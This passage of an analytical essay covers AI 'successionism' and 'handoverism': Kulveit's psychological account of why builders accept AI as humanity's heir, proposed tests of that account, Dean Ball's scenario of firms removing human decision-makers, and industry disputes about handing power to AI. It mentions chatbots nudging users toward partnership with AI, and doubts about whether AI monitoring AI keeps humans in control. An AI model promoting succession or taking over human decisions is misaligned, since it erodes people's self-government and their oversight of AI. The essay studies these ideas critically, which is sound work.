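Jan Kulveit offered an explanation in the October 2025 essay on the "memetics", or spread, of successionism. It starts from the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. Someone who builds AI may want to be the hero of the story but suspect that the work could kill everyone. The same person may believe that technological progress is good but see that its greatest achievement could make human skill worthless. A story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir resolves both conflicts, because the builder is a hero again, progress is still good, and becoming obsolete means that people have finished their work.

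According to Kulveit, successionism is a mixture of older ideas. One is that humans are cruel and ruin the planet. Another is that moral progress means caring about an ever wider circle of beings, which might include machines. A third is that history has a direction nobody can resist. Kulveit doubts that these ideas alone would have spread successionism, since contempt for humanity, for example, puts most people off. Chatbots may now help to spread it, because some of them talk to users about partnership with AI or cosmic evolution.

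This fits the laboratory employee in Ruxandra Teslo's essay, who was building superintelligence while believing that nobody could stop it. But people can explain almost any belief in this way. Fear of AI, for instance, lets worried people feel that they have noticed something everyone else missed. Yudkowsky's history also doesn't fit this explanation, because he decided at seventeen that humanity should produce its successors, before he had built anything, and gave the idea up after he started trying to design an AI.

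Researchers could test Kulveit's explanation by asking people what they think of succession before they join an AI company, a few years later, and after they leave. They could compare the answers with those of people who know as much about AI but don't build it. If Kulveit is right, approval should rise among the builders, especially those who think their work is dangerous, and fall among those who leave. If approval is already high when people arrive, the companies are attracting believers instead of creating them. Researchers could also show engineers evidence that their work might end in disaster, then offer half of them a practical way to make it safer. On Kulveit's account, the other half should find succession more appealing, because they still need to relieve their discomfort.

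### Handing over decisions

In late 2026 people in the industry began arguing about "handoverism", the plan or expectation that humans will let AI systems take over important decisions. Dean Ball described the expectation in a Harvard lecture, Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*. He imagined a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest money better than people can, even people assisted by AI. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong reason to remove them, as do the owners of every competing company. Butler's mill owners installed power looms for the same reason. Humans could lose their leading place through such decisions without anybody wanting them to.

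The dispute became public in November. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believe that humans will and should safely hand over authority to AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Alexandr Wang, the top AI executive at Meta, had recently posted that he rejected transferring control of society to AI, and Altman had called for people to keep authority over the future. Anthropic disputed the report. Amodei called the accusation "absurd" and turning governance over to AI "a bad idea" in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

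Amodei argued that defenders of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions than democracy can make. Even if they were right, he wrote, people should not give up self-government for efficiency, and they should not accept government by AI for that reason either. He distinguished this from letting AI design a cancer drug or write software, which he often favours. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, and thought the accusation largely reflected a claim that OpenAI often spreads. AI companies compete for staff and customers, so their executives have a motive to make one another sound sinister.

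Mowshowitz was less impressed by the companies' alternatives to a handover. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants to use AI to monitor other AI so that people can stay in control, but he thinks we will lose control on our present course. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, observed that opposing a handover in principle is easy, but organisations have succeeded by giving more and more of themselves to the machines. If he is right, what the organisations' leaders want may not matter much.

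A permanent handover of power would make AI humanity's successor, but a person can favour a handover without believing that humanity exists to produce successors. Someone might want AI to govern because it would look after people better, just as patients let surgeons make decisions because they want to get well. That person would have no reason to hand over power if people would be worse off under AI, while Faggella would still have a reason as long as the AI was a worthy successor.
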